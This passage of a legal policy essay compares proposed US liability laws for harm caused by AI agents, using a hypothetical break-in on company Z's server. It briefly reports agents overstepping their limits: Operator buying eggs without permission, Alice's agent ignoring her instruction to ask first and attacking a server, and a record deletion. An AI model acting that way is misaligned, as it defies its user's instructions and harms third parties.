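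Customers can discipline a company without suing it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission. Few people would sue over that amount, but bad publicity gives a company a reason to fix the fault. Third parties harmed by an agent, however, have no purchase to withhold. If society wants more AI than developers would build if they were liable for those harms, a subsidy would spread the cost among everyone who benefits, while a weak liability rule puts it on the people harmed.

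Companies may worry more about the size and unpredictability of the damages than about the principle. *Acting with AI* warns that radically unpredictable liability could discourage innovation or drive companies to friendlier jurisdictions. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues describe how American rules for nuclear accidents limit companies' exposure. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. The researchers suggest similar layers for AI disasters, with a mutual insurer owned by the developers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that state support could leave the public bearing the losses while companies keep the profits. Requiring developers to pay for the government's guarantee in advance would reduce this danger. None of this seems necessary for a $1,000,000 loss like Z's.

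The strongest objection to making developers pay for everything is that users would be careless. This problem did not appear in the first example because the user's care was too expensive to be worthwhile. Some precautions are much cheaper, such as giving the agent a token that cannot delete data. If the user's care cost 1 instead of 3, the lowest total would be 5.50, with both parties taking care. Making the developer pay everything would still give 7, because the user would have no reason to take care. A fixed 50/50 split would also give 7, because only the user would take care.

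A fixed split would lead both parties to take precautions only if the developer's share were between about 57% and 60%, and no legislature could know the figures well enough to choose a share in that range. If users paid for harm caused by their carelessness and developers paid for the rest, the total cost would fall to 5.50 without anyone having to find the right percentage. Jurors would, however, have to distinguish a user who gave an agent a token with unrestricted access from one who missed a single bad request among fifty.

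## How would the proposed laws divide liability?

The proposals before American lawmakers differ mainly in whom the victim could collect from first. This matters because whoever pays first bears the risk that the others cannot reimburse it. Some proposals would hold the developer liable. Others would also hold the deployer liable, protect developers who disclose enough about their products, or pay victims from a fund.

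None of the federal bills and drafts below had become law by early December 2026. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and a member would have to introduce it again.

### The White House case for existing law

In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration argued that courts could deal with harm from AI without new rules. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said existing liability law would work better. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bessent telling Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate".

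Bessent's statement goes further than the existing law he was defending, which makes a company liable for harm caused by what it builds only if the victim proves a defect or a careless breach of duty. A statute that did what he described would be closer to the strictest of the bills he considered unnecessary.

The administration also relied on promises. On 29 September, AI executives signed what Trump called a "morally binding" commitment to safety values, including layers of controls and audits, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Z could not sue anyone for breaking that commitment, but it could cite the document as evidence of the precautions that the companies considered reasonable.

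Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that courts have not decided whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators at a hearing on 30 September that judges could adapt centuries-old liability principles to AI, and that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could support lawsuits. But he also asked Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

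Ryan Calo made a better case for existing law when he told Axios that negligence claims can push AI companies to test more rigorously, as they have in computer security. But that process is slow. The Florida jury reached its Autopilot verdict more than six years after the crash, and the appeal was still pending a year later. A claimant with a $1,000,000 loss may not be able to afford the litigation needed to set a precedent for others.

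### Charging the developer first

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Legislators publish such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. Stanciuc reports that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

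Z would then not have to prove that anyone skipped a test or left out a control. If every party had been careful, the developer would pay for the $1,000,000 loss that Z would bear under negligence law.

The division of liability depends largely on who counts as the developer. Trahan's press release says the purpose is to hold AI developers accountable for harm that their own agents cause. That description fits Company Y, which built the assistant, at least as well as it fits the company that trained the model. If only the model's trainer counted as the developer, Y could sell a poorly tested assistant and leave the trainer to pay, unless the trainer could recover the money under its contract or state law.

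Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) propose a narrower law on hacking by AI agents, the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that both developers and operators would face civil and criminal liability. When Hawley announced the bill, he wanted AI firms to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, Roll Call reports. Companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes would also face criminal penalties for hacking. Stanciuc describes the developer's obligation differently, as a duty to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills.

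The two descriptions would lead to different results for Z. A company is careless if it overlooks a danger that a reasonable company would have noticed, but it is usually reckless only if it knew of a serious danger and disregarded it. If nobody at Y considered that a booking assistant might attack a server, Y may have failed to set reasonable limits without being reckless. An operator who gives an agent hacking tools and no restrictions is a much clearer case of recklessness. Alice, who told her agent to ask before any high-impact step, was plainly not reckless.

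In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills for lawmakers to adopt. One, summarised in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

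Under the bill, all the frontier developers in a supply chain would be jointly and severally liable, and would then divide the cost according to how much each one's conduct contributed to the harm. Deployers, toolmakers and end users would pay nothing, and a contract could not force them to reimburse a frontier developer. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by other people's versions of the model. As under California's AB 316, no defendant could argue that the model had acted on its own.

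Z's loss is a thousandth of the $1 billion threshold, so the bill would not help it. But the threshold can also apply to total harm over any 12-month period. A thousand break-ins like Z's in one year might qualify together if a court treated the losses as property damage. The first victims to sue could not know whether the total would reach the threshold.

The institute's other bill would apply to smaller losses. *Future of Life Institute's Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product (2026)* proposes that frontier models count as products under each state's existing law, which would end the argument over whether they are services. The developer would be the manufacturer unless somebody else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Courts would consider a model's human controls, security and pre-release testing when deciding whether it was defective.

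The summary of this second bill confines liability to frontier developers, but it also allows joint and several liability for distributors and deployers, with shares based on each party's actual contribution. A legislature would have to resolve this inconsistency. Z might lose either way, because the bill leaves the rest of state product law in place and many states restrict product claims for purely financial loss.

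### A federal product law with a role for deployers

The most detailed bill is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, S. 2937, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Richard Durbin introduced in September 2025. Three more senators had joined them by March 2026, but PolicyRisk's page tracking the bill lists no votes on it.

The bill would create a federal product liability claim against the developer of an AI system. A claimant could succeed by proving careless design, careless warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect. A developer would be liable for a dangerous defect even if it had taken all possible care. The bill defines design to include unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer could not treat them as separate from its design. A jury could also infer a defect without proof of a specific flaw if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect.

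Harm under the bill includes financial and reputational injury. That would help the identity theft victims in the Alice case, whom the EU's Product Liability Directive leaves out. Z's right to sue is less certain. The bill's headings mention harm to businesses, and its definition of a claimant can include a company, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only the federal Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

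The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, which includes Company Y. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates one, even for personal purposes, which includes Alice. Deployers are liable in the same way as developers if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it.

Suppose a clinic buys Y's assistant and uses it as Y intended, but the assistant leaks patients' records and the patients sue both companies. If Y is in the case, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay, the court must dismiss the clinic when the clinic asks. If Y is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the clinic may have to pay everything Y would have owed. It could then seek reimbursement from Y, but might recover little.

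The clinic could leave the federal case even if it had carelessly given the assistant access to every record, because carelessness is neither a modification nor an intentional misuse. The patients would then have to sue the clinic for negligence under state law, which the bill allows unless the state law conflicts with it.

The rule about absent developers could also apply to Alice, because its text is not limited to businesses, though its sponsors probably had businesses in mind. If Y went bankrupt and the company that trained the model was beyond the court's reach, a judge could make her pay in their place, even though she had done nothing wrong. The judge could also refuse, because the rule provides only that a deployer "may" be liable.

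The wording on shared fault is also unclear. A developer and a deployer who both contributed would each be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" they had caused, which mixes joint and several liability with several liability. If the patients lost $1,000,000 and the clinic caused 30% of it by misusing the assistant, the clinic could owe $1,000,000 under joint and several liability or $300,000 under several liability.

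The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm had happened earlier. It would require foreign developers to appoint a representative in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make it easier to sue them and harder for a court to hold the deployer liable instead.

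MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere that would apply product liability to AI. Some states have proposed making developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow a recognised framework for managing risk.

### Protecting developers who disclose enough

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, S. 2081, in 2025. Haykel explains that when licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers, engineers or financial advisers use an AI system in their work, its developer would be immune from claims over the system's errors. In return, the developer would have to publish and update documents on the system's training data, intended uses, limitations, known failures and safeguards. Immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud. Under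 the text at Congress.wiki, state claims would also survive for knowing misrepresentation and for use outside professional work.

The bill would not affect the break-in, because Alice is not a professional. But suppose a doctor relies on an AI system that recommends the wrong dose, the patient loses $1,000,000, and a jury would put 30% of the fault on the doctor and 70% on the developer. Under the bill, the patient could sue only the doctor. In a state with several liability, the patient would collect $300,000 if juries count the immune developer's fault. If they do not, the doctor could owe the full $1,000,000.

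California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, offered developers legal protection in exchange for certification rather than disclosure. Private organisations approved by the state attorney general would audit developers who volunteered. Certified developers would have a defence against lawsuits in California over injury or property damage.

Haykel suggests that a legislature could narrow such protection by capping the damages a certified developer owes, or by giving it immunity only against customers who had agreed to use the product. Under the second option, Alice could not sue the developer over her unwanted classes, but Z could still sue over the break-in. This seems the better design, since Alice can read the documents before she signs up and Z has no such choice.

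### Paying the victim before settling the shares

IMDA's group in Singapore discussed two ways to organise strict liability along a supply chain. In the first, several parties could all be liable to the victim and then divide the cost through contribution claims. In the second, one named party could pay the victim first and then recover from the others.

In the earlier example, where a jury divided the fault between Alice, Y and the developer, naming Y as the first payer would leave Y $650,000 out of pocket, the same as when Z chooses to collect from Y under joint and several liability. If Y were bankrupt, Z might get nothing, but if Y and the developer were both strictly liable to Z, Z could collect from the developer instead.

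If the law names one party to pay, the victim doesn't have to investigate the supply chain, but the victim gets compensated only if that party has money or insurance. Compulsory insurance solves this problem for automated cars in Germany and the UK, but not yet for AI agents.

Both methods also need a rule for the second stage, especially when nobody was careless, because the percentages in the example come from comparing fault. The Future of Life Institute would divide the cost according to each developer's contribution to the harm. Those contributions are hard to measure if the break-in needed both the model's behaviour and Y's missing control. A court could split the loss equally, as England's Court of Appeal did with the flooded factory, or a statute could fix the shares in advance.

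A no-fault fund would remove the defendant from the first stage altogether. Haykel gives three American precedents:

- Twelve states have no-fault motor insurance, but injured people can still sue over severe injuries.
- The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which the industry finances, has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s.
- The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays when those responsible for a spill cannot or will not, and then tries to recover the money from them.

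For AI agents, a fund would need a list of covered losses and a payment for each. Haykel suggests the list could include unauthorised transactions and disruption to businesses. Z would have to prove only that its loss happened and was on the list. Haykel recommends starting with a trial in one area, such as agents that handle money, and covering unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. Such a trial might cover Alice's unwanted year of classes, but it would probably exclude both the $31 eggs that Operator bought and Z's outage.

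### Duties, preemption and loyalty to the user

Some federal drafts would affect who pays without setting out a complete system of liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act, released by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Under the draft, developers and deployers would owe a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override certain state rules on AI but let states give people stronger protection. The administration announced its own National AI Legislative Framework at about the same time, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

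A statutory duty of care could remove one of Z's main obstacles, which is showing that its relationship with Y was close enough for Y to owe it a duty. Z would still have to prove that Y was careless and that this caused Z's loss. If Y and the developer both owed the duty, a court would still have to divide the loss between them.

The Great American AI Act, another discussion draft from Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Those that failed to comply would face civil penalties and court orders, neither of which compensates a victim. The audits might still give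 Z useful evidence.

The block on state laws could change the outcome of a lawsuit more directly. If the final wording covered laws such as AB 316, Y could again argue in California that its agent had acted autonomously. AB 316 would stay in force if the wording covered only rules on how companies train and test models, because that law regulates what defendants may argue in court.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. Under the bill, agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act*). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), agents and, in effect, their providers would also have to follow the user's instructions, avoid foreseeable harm, use reasonable skill and care, and keep records that others can audit. Users could not waive these duties. The Federal Trade Commission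 would register providers and penalise breaches.

Alice's agent ignored her instruction to ask first, so Y would probably have breached such a duty to her. That does not settle who pays Z. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill has no rule for dividing losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent exceeds its authority. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a room that costs far more than expected. The bill is also written for agents that enter large platforms through a dedicated connection, whereas Alice's assistant operated a screen as a person does. The Senate Commerce Committee was considering the bill when Davis Wright Tremaine described it, and it had not become law by December 2026.

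### The break-in under each proposal

The table shows what each main proposal would mean for Z's $1,000,000 claim. The last three rows assume that the law covers financial loss.

| Proposal | Who pays Z first | What Z must prove | What is left to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, as the White House prefers | Any party that Z proves liable | Carelessness and a duty, or a defective product, and causation | Her share, if she was careless |
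| CLAIM Act draft | The developer, possibly including Company Y | That the agent caused the loss | Probably nothing |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | A reckless developer or operator | Reckless design or deployment | Nothing, because she was not reckless |
| Future of Life Institute, catastrophic harm | Nobody, because the loss is too small | Does not apply | Existing law applies |
| Future of Life Institute, models as products | The developer, if its model is a frontier model | A defect, under state law | Existing law applies |
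| AI LEAD Act | Y or the developer, if Z has a right to sue | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect | Usually nothing, but perhaps the whole loss if neither company can answer for it |
| RISE Act | No change, because Alice is not a professional | No change | No change |
| Shared strict liability | Any company the law makes liable | That the agent caused the loss | A contribution claim, if the law allows one against users |
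| One party pays first | The named party, such as Y | That the agent caused the loss | A claim from Y, if she was careless |
| No-fault fund | The fund | That the loss is on the list | Nothing, or a claim from the fund if she was careless |

Few of the new rules would make Alice's supervision an issue between her and Z. It would come up mainly afterwards, if a company or fund that had paid Z tried to recover some of the money from her.

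### Objections and replies

Developers can object that the CLAIM draft would make them pay for other companies' carelessness. PocketOS and its cloud host both contributed to the deletion of the rental firms' records. If a car rental firm could collect its entire loss from the company that trained the model, PocketOS and the host would have less reason to take more care. Supporters can reply that the developer should pay the victim and then recover from the others, but this works only if the final law includes a right of contribution that contracts cannot override. Anat Lior similarly argues in Axios that leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share.

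A catastrophe threshold treats similar victims differently. Victims of a failure that destroyed $999 million of property would have to prove carelessness or a defect, while victims of one that destroyed $1 billion would not. The institute can reply that its bill leaves all existing claims in place, so nobody would be worse off, and that strict liability has traditionally applied only to unusually dangerous activities. A bigger weakness is that the largest disasters would cost more than any developer could pay. Weil's plan for catastrophic risk includes compulsory insurance, but the bill's listed provisions do not.

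Recklessness is a poor test for a problem that often comes from inattention. As with hacking law, a company that was not watching its agents may have a better defence than one that noticed the danger and hesitated. Hawley could reply that nobody should face criminal penalties for an ordinary mistake. That justifies a high standard for crimes, but Congress could still allow compensation for harm caused by carelessness.

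Small businesses have reason to object to the AI LEAD Act, since a clinic that used an assistant properly could end up paying for a bankrupt supplier's defect. The reply is that the clinic chose the supplier and could have picked one with insurance, while its patients had no say. That argument is persuasive for a business but not for Alice, who cannot be expected to study the accounts of a company that sells her a booking assistant. Congress could protect consumers like her by limiting the rule to commercial deployers.

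The RISE Act relies on the professional to catch mistakes. Its defenders can argue that doctors and lawyers are trained to judge a tool, usually carry insurance, and would benefit from documents that developers might otherwise keep secret. Haykel doubts that the documents would be good enough, because companies have no settled standards for disclosing risks. The defenders' case is also much weaker for agents than for tools that only give advice. A lawyer can correct a draft before filing it, but supervises in name only if an agent files the document overnight. The immunity would then shift the loss from the company that designed the agent to a person who never saw the mistake.

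Haykel argues that private auditors certifying developers under bills such as SB 813 might compete by being lenient, because they would depend on those developers' fees. The attorney general could withdraw an auditor's approval, but might lack the expertise to recognise outdated tests.

A no-fault fund can weaken the incentive to be careful, because a developer whose agents do harm shares the cost with its competitors. The fund could address this by seeking repayment from those responsible, as the oil spill fund does. If membership is voluntary, the safest companies may leave to avoid subsidising the others. Compulsory membership would prevent this. Haykel also points out that nobody has enough data on agents' failures to set contributions accurately, and he suggests a federal programme for reporting incidents. A small trial could collect some of that data before a legislature committed to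 a national fund.

The objection to blocking state laws is that victims could lose rights before Congress gives them anything in return. Technology companies can answer that one national standard is easier to follow than fifty, and the Great American AI Act would block state laws for only three years. Trahan has worked on both drafts, and a bargain could combine them, since her CLAIM draft would create the federal claim that the other lacks. If Congress passed only the block on state laws, and its wording covered AB 316, Z would lose one of the few rules that already help it.
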